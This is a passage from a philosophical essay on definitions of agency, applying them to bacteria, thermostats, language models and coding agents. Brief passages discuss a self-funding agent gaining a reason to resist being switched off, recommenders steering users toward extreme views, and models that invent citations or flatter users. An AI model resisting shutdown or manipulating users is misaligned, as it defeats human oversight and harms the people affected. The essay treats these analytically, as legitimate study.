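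But evolution, not the bacterium, determined what was relevant. It left the bacterium with receptors for certain chemicals, which looks a lot like a small world. Current language models also often cope well with badly defined problems. Someone can ask for a report to be "less boring" and get a sensible revision. Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't handle ambiguity has therefore held up poorly, as has Haugeland's claim about embarrassing stories. Jaeger could reply that a language model's world is still small because everything in it is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. But every English sentence is also a sequence of characters from a fixed list, and people still use English to discuss problems that nobody has defined.

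He grants that a computer could simulate autopoiesis to some extent, because self-producing patterns in simple grid programs have been familiar since John von Neumann's work. But he thinks such a simulation would always be incomplete and would not be alive, partly because it would still need separate hardware. He concludes that true general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

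### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

A more careful version of the view does not require life. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, and found a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this and held that each is necessary for agency and all three together are sufficient.

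*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. They conclude that some things must define themselves. That seems right, but it shows only that observers must define themselves, and leaves open whether everything that acts must do so.

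*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of what happens between it and its environment. It needn't supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one always find the source by measuring which side has more influence. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a change in the conditions of the interaction, which they write as follows:

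- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. For example, a diver uses her muscles to leave the ledge, and after that gravity determines nearly all of her motion.

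*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in that person's body but serve no norm, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but it is the mother who acts.

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, it drives its own flagella, and its swimming helps keep it alive.

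A thermostat fails at least two of the three conditions for agency set by Barandiaran and colleagues. It lacks individuality, because a factory made it and it does nothing to maintain itself. It also lacks a norm of its own, because the 20-degree target belongs to the householder and the thermostat is not harmed if the room stays cold. Asymmetry is less clear, because the thermostat does change the conditions in the room by switching on the boiler. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of the other two, so strictly the thermostat fails all three. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds that a system can correct disturbances, and even maintain itself, without anticipating anything. If so, even a thermostat that kept itself in repair would be a rather limited agent.

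Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the conditions to ChatGPT. They found that it lacks individuality because it is built and maintained by people rather than by its own activity. It isn't even obvious what the individual would be. The candidates include the text being processed, the trained network and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. They also found no normativity, because the error measure used in training came from outside and nothing threatens the system if it answers badly. As evidence, they point out that it can often identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them otherwise.

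Barandiaran and Almendros reached a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and it runs to the next output without any norm of its own to guide it. But each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes its own course. They call the model a "library-that-talks" and say its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from text that people wrote for purposes.

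### Agents that run for hours

Barandiaran and Almendros discussed language-model agents with added memory, planning, self-checking and tools. They thought these additions increased asymmetry but left the other two conditions unmet. That conclusion may need revisiting, because developers in 2026 let such agents work for hours, keep notes between sessions and begin tasks in response to events.

The argument from asymmetry, that these systems don't initiate action, has weakened a good deal. An AI agent that watches a server at night and restarts it after a crash changes the conditions of its own later work without a person prompting it at that moment. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that most public language models wait for requests because engineers built them that way, not because machines can't initiate action. This seems correct, since a developer can remove the limitation with a timer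 and a loop.

The evidence about unnoticed mistakes has weakened as well. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault without being asked. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that language models can't evaluate their outputs without external signals. But a carpenter also relies on an external signal when she checks a shelf with a spirit level. The paper's stronger objection is that people outside the system decide what counts as success. That is still true of the coding agent, whose tests and instructions normally come from a user.

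The case for individuality has changed least. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a self-sustaining network could consist of habits, not only chemical reactions, so one might look for such a network in an agent's notes. Suppose an agent writes that it should always test before publishing, reads the note the next day, tests, and records that testing helped. The note and the practice then support each other. But their definition also requires that each process would run down without the others, and a note on a disk doesn't run down.

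An engineer could make the agent's existence more precarious by requiring it to earn money for its own computing and having it permanently lose its memory if the money ran out. *OpenLife* (2026) takes a similar approach to language-model agents, and treats lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. An agent that supported itself this way would come much closer to meeting the conditions, although it still wouldn't make its own parts. It would not obviously plan or pursue a task any better than the same agent with its computing paid for by someone else. It might well be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to resist being switched off, which most developers don't want.

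By the 2009 conditions, the usual AI agents of 2026 are still not agents, mainly because they lack individuality and their norms come from outside them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead require that a system's actions and the goals it forms depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its abilities and surroundings. In their view, a single cell is not an agent because its reaction to light depends on what kind of cell it is, not on its own past. They thought the language models of 2024 did not qualify either, but that adding memory and suitable tools might produce an agent. A system that keeps notes could therefore qualify even though a bacterium does not.

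### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a preprint, gives a different reason for denying that language models have norms of their own. The argument is not about life, and a bacterium would presumably fail Sarma's test as well. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
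2. It must also be able to stop what it is doing when it detects that it is about to cross one.
3. In a language model trained on human feedback, maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output.
4. A system of that kind trades everything against everything else and never simply stops.
5. Therefore such a model can't respond to norms, and is an instrument and not an agent.

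In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers. A second network learns to predict the rankings and gives each answer a single score, and further training adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. Sarma points out that this score has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user can add 101, the system will give up accuracy to please the user.

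Step 3 is the main step, and it confuses the training of a model with its operation. During training, a procedure adjusts the network to raise the score. Once training ends, the network normally runs without any score, and nothing in the way it produces the next token compares 100 with 101. The noughts-and-crosses table is a simple example of the same thing: a maximising search filled it in, but the program that reads it maximises nothing. (Some systems do generate several answers and use a scoring network to pick one, and Sarma's description fits those better.)

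Sarma accepts this distinction for people. In the preprint, he or she answers the objection that evolution optimised humans too by saying that evolution produced creatures that carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness, so their minds can work by another logic. The same could be true of a trained network. A training score that trades accuracy against politeness could still produce a network that never invents a legal citation, or one that invents citations whenever the user seems eager for them. Someone has to examine or test the network to find out which it is.

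Step 4 is doubtful too, even for a system that does optimise. A route planner for lorries can first remove every road with a low bridge and then find the shortest route among the rest, so no saving in distance will make it choose a road with a low bridge. Sarma would call this an external rule rather than a norm, because a norm also has to cover cases that nobody listed. That distinction is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with maximising.

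Sarma's examples of failure are real. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up and had told them existed. Language models also agree with users' mistakes, and people find prompts that get past their refusals. This is good evidence that many of the models' boundaries fail under pressure. People's boundaries fail too, but Sarma treats that as a failure to use a capacity they have, and treats the same failure in a model as proof that it has no such capacity. Only step 3 could justify the different treatment. Without step 3, the argument gives a good reason to check a model's citations, but it doesn't show that no trained model could respond to a norm.

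### Where goals come from

Jaeger and Sarma both rely on the fact that people supply a machine's objective. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that organisms, unlike artificial systems, do not receive their goals from outside. The obvious reply is that evolution gave organisms their goals. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors did and left more descendants than their rivals, not because it chose that goal.

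Defenders can answer that evolution had no purpose for the bacterium to serve, whereas an engineer has a purpose for a program. They can also say that natural selection explains how the bacterium came to exist, while its norms depend on what it needs now. The second answer is better, but it gives up the claim about origins, because if only the present organisation matters, it doesn't matter who or what produced it. Jaeger's remark about the biological laboratory commits him to this as well, since anything that came out of a laboratory would owe its existence to people with purposes.

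Dog breeding shows that a tendency can operate even when nobody present has the purpose it was bred for. A border collie that has never seen a sheep may try to herd children in a park. Breeders produced this tendency for their own purposes, but nobody in the park wants the children herded, and the dog isn't doing it for a farmer. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares the ends of AI systems to the function of a bed, which comes from its makers and users. But if everyone forgot what beds were for, a bed would do nothing to get anyone to sleep. An AI system that kept steering towards some result after its makers had stopped wanting it would be more like the collie. Whether any present system does this is an empirical question.

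Not all of an organism's goals serve its survival. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice makes sense because it benefits offspring or relatives. That explains why salmon evolved to do this, but it doesn't appeal to the salmon's own self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros can better explain goals that don't serve survival, because they think a person also maintains an identity made up of habits and a sense of who they are. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right, which doesn't help maintain her metabolism. But if maintaining an identity made of habits is enough to have goals, then being biologically alive is no longer what gives a creature its goals.

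### A robot that repairs itself

A robot might find its own power, make its own spare parts and replace the worn ones, and soon break down if it stopped. Such a robot would seem to meet the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this, because they say life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. Jaeger would probably reject it if the robot ran on an ordinary computer with separate software. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes the same split in this tradition between writers who tie autonomy to metabolism and those who allow artificial forms of self-maintenance.

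Suppose the robot's job is to weld car bodies. If self-maintenance gives it a goal of its own, that goal is to keep itself running. Welding would still be its owner's goal, unless the robot had to weld to earn its spare parts. Yet if the robot began welding things it shouldn't, most people would want to know about the welding. Self-maintenance may well explain how anything came to matter to anyone, and it's a serious candidate for what premise 4 is about, but we can learn much less from it about which results a machine will work towards.

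Others reject the search for a single threshold. Symons and Abumusab, to whom van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are replying, think it more useful to study agency in dimensions and degrees, as do Chai and Railton. The three conditions suit this approach better than the yes-or-no verdicts based on them suggest. Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and the language model partly met the asymmetry condition. On a graded account, a bacterium would score high on self-maintenance and low on planning, and a coding agent would do the reverse.

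Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil answer that a threshold is still needed, because people treat agents differently from other things. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. But the owner only needs to know what the cat tends to do, and she would also move the mug if a robot vacuum kept bumping into the table.

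## The view that an agent responds to what its actions bring about

The owner of a cat that pushes things off tables might suppose that it wants attention and has learned that a crash brings her running. She can then predict that it will go for a vase it has never touched and leave the mugs alone when the house is empty. She will probably predict its behaviour better this way than by keeping a list of everything it has pushed off. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) built a theory of mind on predictions like these. His early paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He came to think that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

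If he was right, an agent needs neither a metabolism nor a first-person perspective. But almost anything might then count as an agent, so later writers have looked for a stricter test.

### Predicting with beliefs and desires

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as when we predict where a rock will roll. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. Someone who presses "print" does this, and needs no electronics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, quotes Dennett's procedure, which has four steps:

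1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

As a rule of thumb, we assume that a thing believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, people who came to a pub to discuss AI will remember the discussion better than the score of the football match showing there. For human desires, we can start with what nearly everyone wants, such as food, comfort and staying alive. We assume perfect rationality at first, then assume less when someone proves forgetful or bad at logic.

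The predictions are coarse. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that we can predict a thirsty animal will go to the water it sees, but not how fast or by what route.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted the view that having a belief is like having a virus, a plain fact about what is inside a person, with the view that it is like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. He wanted to keep something of both, and tested his position with a story about Martians, which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces. The Martians are so good at physics that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by following the particles on Wall Street, without ever needing to suppose that anyone there wants or believes anything. This seems to make us believers only to observers who are worse at physics than the Martians.

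Dennett denied this, because he thought the patterns we find from the intentional stance are really there. A broker can sell shares by telephoning, typing an order or asking a colleague. The particles move very differently in each case, but the shares get sold in all three, and a Martian who ignored what the broker wanted would miss what the cases have in common. Dennett compared such patterns to a computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. People have built a working Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, out of these squares. Only someone who knows what a Turing machine is will recognise it, but it is there even if nobody does.

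This is a good argument that the patterns are objective, but a weaker one that belief is only a pattern. Searle could agree that "it wants my queen" predicts Deep Blue's moves and still deny that Deep Blue wants anything. Dennett answered that nobody can draw a non-arbitrary line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find it convenient to treat that way. Searle did draw a non-arbitrary line, at consciousness, but nobody can tell which side of it a machine is on.

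### Why a thermostat barely counts

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows how the stance applies to a thermostat. In his example, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it.

Dennett accepted such descriptions, with two reservations. One is that nothing in the thermostat's control mechanism ties it to temperature, since an engineer could connect it to a float and a valve and have it regulate the water in a tank. So the thermostat believes at most, as Frankish puts it, that something is too something, not that the room is too hot.

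The other reservation is that the description adds almost nothing to our predictions. Dennett advised against using the intentional stance unless it gives predictions that we can't feasibly get from the physical or design stance. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can already predict when it will switch on. Bennett contrasts this with predictions like "It will go after that rabbit somehow". The animal might run round the hedge, dig under it or wait at the other end, and each of these has its own detailed physical explanation, but the one prediction covers them all. A thermostat does the same thing every time by the same mechanism, so there is no such variety for a prediction to cover.

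Dennett imagined giving the thermostat several ways of sensing temperature, then general vision. If someone moved this device to a water tank, it would register the change and respond to it. The richer its links to the world, the fewer situations its inner states would fit, and the more sense it would make to call those states beliefs about this particular room. Dennett saw no point in this series of improvements at which real belief begins. He also thought we look for representations inside a system because the stance already works on it, so they can't be what first entitles us to use the stance.

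### Whether everything maximises something

The obvious worry about this approach is that we can find a goal for anything if we are ingenious enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point precisely in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a response to an argument about powerful AI. The argument starts from several theorems, which show that if an agent's choices don't maximise expected utility (a score for how good outcomes are, averaged by their probability), some other strategy would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. A very capable AI should therefore look to us like a maximiser, and many people think maximisers are dangerous.

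Shah replied that every possible policy looks like a maximiser. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be the next action. Then define a utility function U as follows:

- U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h
- U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and a system that departs from it scores less.

One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it could also roll forward or stay still, and that its utility function U gives 1 for each twitch, whatever has happened before, and 0 for any other action. Over ten steps the robot scores 10. If it rolled forward once to escape a falling shelf, it would score 9. So the robot maximises its utility, although nobody would say that it is trying to do anything.

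If its battery runs down after an hour, the robot lies still, so U must give 1 for lying still after any history in which the battery is flat. A robot that really wanted to twitch would have gone to the charger in time. We couldn't have learned from U that this one wouldn't, because we had to watch the robot before we could write down a function to match.

Shah adds that the robot could still be intelligent, since some part of it might predict the future very accurately without influencing what it does. He concludes that we learn nothing about whether a system has goals from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

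Dennett can answer the same objection, that we could credit anything with a desire to do exactly what it does. His advice about when to use the intentional stance implies that a good ascription has to be simpler than a list of the behaviour. "It knows the rules and wants to win" is short, yet it picks out a good move in every one of the thousands of positions in noughts and crosses. If a robot's every action came from an earlier coin toss, the utility function would be as long as the list of tosses. For the twitching robot, "it always twitches" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a desire to twitch doesn't simplify it. Shah allows that a machine with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed. Such a function has to be fairly simple, presumably because one with an entry for every history would never fit in the machine.

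This answers the triviality objection, but it doesn't exclude enough. Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised the idea in 2018, defining an agent as a system whose behaviour we can compress by assuming an objective. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues find two faults with this definition. First, if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe may pass, because nothing could stop the water better. The noughts-and-crosses table would pass too, because assuming the objective of winning compresses its entries very well.

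Shah raised a related worry in a comment on jbkjr's essay. People who worry about AI want to know what a system will do in circumstances nobody has seen. Past success in predicting its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it doesn't alone explain why those predictions should keep working. jbkjr agreed that an argument that AI is dangerous also needs assumptions about how the system works inside. The two noughts-and-crosses programs are a simple example, since they make identical moves only while the game stays the same.

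### The causal definition

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They start from Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons. It does something because it expects a result that it wants, so it would do something else if it learned that the result would be different. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

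The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

The model has two kinds of variable. *Object-level* variables record what happens in one round: which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism* variables record how those things come about: the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on the right. (This use of "mechanism" has nothing to do with the contrast between mechanisms and agents.)

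If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The other cases work the same way.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

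A mouse that wants cheese should switch from heading right to heading left if the cheese usually moves to the left. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If both happen, it should head right again.

The experimenter has to change the mechanism and give the mouse a chance to find out, for example by changing where the cheese usually is over many rounds. Secretly moving the cheese in a single round changes only an object-level variable. The mouse will go right as usual, so the experimenter can't learn from this whether it is an agent.

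To test for adaptation, the experimenter changes one mechanism other than the mouse's rule, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the rule changes. This isn't enough by itself, because things can change for reasons unrelated to their effects. A wooden door sticks in wet weather, but it would stick just as much if it led nowhere. So the experimenter also breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position, perhaps by dropping it on a random square whichever way it heads. The mouse's choice then can't affect whether it reaches the cheese. If its rule stops responding to where the cheese is, the mouse was responding because of what its choice brought about.

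A similar step separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals, but only under fairly strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. Real agents don't always do so, since a mouse, for example, can get distracted. If a real system fails to adapt to a change, it may not be an agent, or it may be slow, or the change may not have been clear to it.

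They also apply the method to systems that recommend videos or articles. Such a system may learn to push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable and so easier to get clicks from. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. In the usual diagram of this arrangement, the system seems to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

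Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system's policy would be different if people's opinions reacted differently to what they saw. It would be if engineers fitted the user model to past clicks, because different reactions would have produced different clicks, a different user model and therefore a different policy. On that reading, the system steers people's opinions towards whatever gets clicks, although it never sees an actual click. The conclusion may not follow if the engineers obtained the user model in some other way, and the usual diagram doesn't show how they obtained it.

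The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves the cheese out of the model, she will conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. Actor-critic systems, a common design for machines that learn from reward, are a less artificial case. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring. A detailed model contains two agents, an actor that tries to do what the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to be accurate. A coarser model contains a single agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as correct. So the answer depends partly on the observer, as it did for Dennett, although the investigator can't choose the result of the experiment once she has chosen the variables.

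### When three in a row loses

The two noughts-and-crosses programs, one searching ahead and the other reading its moves from a table, always make the same moves under the normal rules. Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. Each program is still supposed to win, and only what counts as winning has changed, so this differs from swapping the program's scores for winning and losing.

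Suppose the program has noughts in two corners and the square between them is empty. Under the old rule, both programs fill the gap and win. Someone then edits the few lines of the searching program that work out who has won, so that three in a row loses. The searching program now looks ahead, finds that filling the gap loses, and plays somewhere else if it can. The table's entry for this position is still to fill the gap, so the table program loses, and it will keep losing this way until somebody rebuilds the table.

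Somebody had to edit both programs, so a sceptic may object that neither adapted by itself. The objection is partly right, because losing alone would never have led the searching program to adapt to the new rule. A program that adjusted its play after each defeat might have adapted, as the mouse would. But the two edits are very different. The searching program received one fact about the game and used it to work out its new moves in thousands of positions. The table holds only moves and has no place for such a fact, so somebody else has to work out its new moves.

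Pattern matching, in the sense of premise 2, means choosing an output without working out what it will bring about. We can therefore use the changed rule to test premise 2 by experiment, which should be useful for systems whose insides nobody understands. There are also proofs that a system that adapts well to enough such changes must contain a world model.

### Whether the maker is part of the agent

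The table's maker could reply that the table did adapt, since he ran the search again and filled in the new moves. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have made the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

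When the maker is a person, this is true but not very interesting, because we already knew that people are agents. For example, engineers would have built a bridge differently if the river had been wider, so the bridge and its engineers together pass the test.

The maker can also be evolution rather than a person. The sphex wasp does badly on the test because she goes on inspecting her burrow however often the entomologist moves the caterpillar. But if entomologists did this to every sphex wasp for long enough, evolution might well produce wasps that skipped the second inspection. Similarly, if sugar became poisonous, most bacteria would probably go on swimming towards it and die, but the descendants of the exceptions might eventually take over. So the lineage fits the causal definition of an agent better than the single bacterium does. Barandiaran and colleagues would say the reverse, because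 it is the single cell that has to keep itself going.

We can't predict what a thing will do without knowing where the adapting happens. The thermostat with the wrong heater will make a cold house colder all winter, and it won't find a way to keep running if someone unplugs it. If its designers still sell it and read the complaints, they will change the next version.

Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that when a system is trained by trial and error on rewards, the training process is an agent, but the finished network, whose weights no longer change, generally isn't. If the environment changed, most of these systems would behave differently only after retraining. Frankish reports a similar remark about language models by the philosopher Anna Strasser. She used Dennett's distinction between Darwinian creatures, whose responses natural selection has fixed, and Skinnerian creatures, which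 learn by trial and error. Strasser suggested that a language model might be Skinnerian during its first phase of training, but is Darwinian again by the time anyone chats with it.

This would put the finished network in the same position as the table, but that doesn't follow just from its numbers being frozen. The searching program is frozen too, apart from the few lines that state the rules, and it still adapts when those lines change. The network's position depends on whether training produced a set of fixed responses or a procedure that takes account of what actions do. Kenton and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they say only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent.

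Some evidence suggests that training can produce such a procedure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses in-context learning, in which a language model learns from its prompt while its parameters stay the same. For example, a model may be better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They use this to answer an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that nobody has a belief unless they can revise it in response to strong evidence. A language model can revise its answers during a session. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it normally loses what it learned when the session ends, although people also forget things.

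Learning what kind of answer someone wants is not yet responding to the effects of one's actions. A test closer to the changed-rule test would be to tell a coding agent that, in this project, the command that normally archives a file deletes it. A good agent would very probably stop using the command for files it had to keep. The sceptic could say that the agent only matched a pattern, because its training data contained many such warnings. A better experiment would use an invented game, let the agent discover what its invented commands do by trying them, and then change their effects halfway through. The same agent might well adapt quickly to a changed command but hardly at all to a change in what its users do with its work. It would then be an agent, in this sense, with respect to some effects of its actions and not others.

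### Whether a chatbot has reasons for what it says

Frankish applies Dennett's stance to chatbots, and chooses it partly because it gives them the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about the novelist Balzac. It said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that Sally, who wants to visit the town where her favourite author was married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting the system with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said Paris. Frankish accepts that such systems sometimes contradict themselves, but he is still willing to credit them with millions of beliefs.

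Frankish calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires. When people say something, they usually want to inform, warn or persuade somebody. On Dennett's procedure, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs that informing anyone could satisfy. He therefore attributes to it a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Similarly, a chess computer wants only to play chess. So on Frankish's view, the chatbot's reason for saying "Berdychiv" is that it is a good move in the game, not that it wants to tell anyone where Balzac was married.

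He argues that we shouldn't say instead that the model wants to predict the next word. To predict the model's behaviour from that desire, we would need to add very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be no easier than working from the model's design. He argues that people aren't just playing the chat game, because they do many things besides talk, and their other behaviour makes sense only if they want more than to keep a conversation going.

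The argument from needs is weaker than the rest. It brings back the view that only living things have goals of their own, which Dennett's approach was supposed to avoid. For Dennett, a creature's needs help us guess what it probably wants, and we test the guess by how well it predicts what the creature does. Frankish can still appeal to parsimony, though, because the single desire, he can say, predicts everything a chatbot says. If a user mentions that her grandfather is afraid of hospitals and will be reading the answer, the chatbot may well leave hospitals out. It might be trying to spare him, or it might be making the cooperative move, and we can't tell which from anything it says in the conversation.

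The second step of the mouse experiment might show whether a chatbot is trying to inform someone or playing the chat game. The experimenter tells the chatbot, in a way that it has no reason to doubt, that a program will delete its answer before anyone reads it. If it was trying to inform someone, it now has no reason to give a correct answer about the wedding. If it was playing the chat game, it should answer as carefully as ever. Most chatbots would probably answer as usual, which would favour Frankish's view. But this would not be conclusive, because many people also keep writing a careful monthly report after learning that nobody reads it.

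Frankish was writing about chatbots, but his reason for attributing a wider range of desires to people now applies to some machines. A coding agent edits files, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. We can predict which file it will open next much better by supposing that it wants the tests to pass than by supposing that it wants to produce cooperative replies. Frankish could say that the agent is playing a bigger game, but calling it a game makes little difference to someone whose real files the agent is changing.

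### Whether language-model agents have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is fairly strong evidence that language models represent the world, so for them the open question is whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In a 2024 study, a version of ChatGPT that had already played the second role tended to make higher offers when it later played the first. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that such models can use game theory. This is weak evidence, because the earlier round might simply have put talk of generosity into the text the model was continuing. A more informative test would be to change the payoffs,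 for example so that a refusal cost the proposer nothing, and see whether the offers fell.

They find coding agents more impressive. A coding agent breaks a large task into parts, writes a plan and follows it. It is natural to say that it believes something about the state of the code and wants to give the user what she asked for. They mention three complications:

- The agent's goals come from the user's prompt.
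- Each session starts from a blank slate, so beliefs don't build up over time.
- Its behaviour comes from several sources at once (the original training, the later training, the developer's instructions and the user's), with no clear order of priority among them.

The first shouldn't trouble anyone who accepts the intentional stance, because we predict a soldier's movements from his orders without asking whether he chose the war. The second is no longer true of agents that keep notes between sessions. The third is more serious, because if the sources conflict, there may be no single set of desires that predicts what the agent will do.

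Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about a related problem. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot. One of their two replies is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could be right, but only if we can say beforehand what would please the user. Otherwise we are again writing down the goal after watching the behaviour.

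The other reply is that each session produces a different agent. The agent in a chess session wants to win the game, while the agent in another session wants to write a poem. This is reasonable when the sessions have different tasks, since "it wants to win this game" then predicts the agent's moves throughout the game. It is much less reasonable if two ways of wording the same request lead to different behaviour. We could say that each wording creates an agent with its own desires, but then we would need a new set of desires for every prompt, much as Shah's utility function needs a new entry for every history.

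## The view that an agent is a whole that holds together

People's desires conflict too. A man may want both to stay in bed and to keep his job, but at eight o'clock he either gets up or he doesn't, and we say that he decided, not that one of his desires did. Some philosophers think agency lies in how a system's parts combine so that it acts as a whole. For them, the premise that matters is premise 3, that no single self unites a computer's steps, but they understand it as a claim about organisation, which may be true of one machine and false of another.

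A *cohesive agent* is a system that resolves conflicts among its parts and has one set of ends governing what the whole does. Unity alone isn't enough for agency. A thermostat is perfectly unified because it has no conflicts to resolve, but few people would call it an agent on that basis. A system also needs ends, and philosophers who hold this view mainly try to explain when an end belongs to the whole system and not just to a part of it.

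### Korsgaard on parts and wholes

When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks, but the kick isn't the patient's action. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008) holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from some force working in the person.

Christine Korsgaard contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the "Combat Model", which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are separate forces, and whichever wins determines what the person does. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different roles. Desires propose actions, and reason accepts or rejects them on behalf of the whole person.

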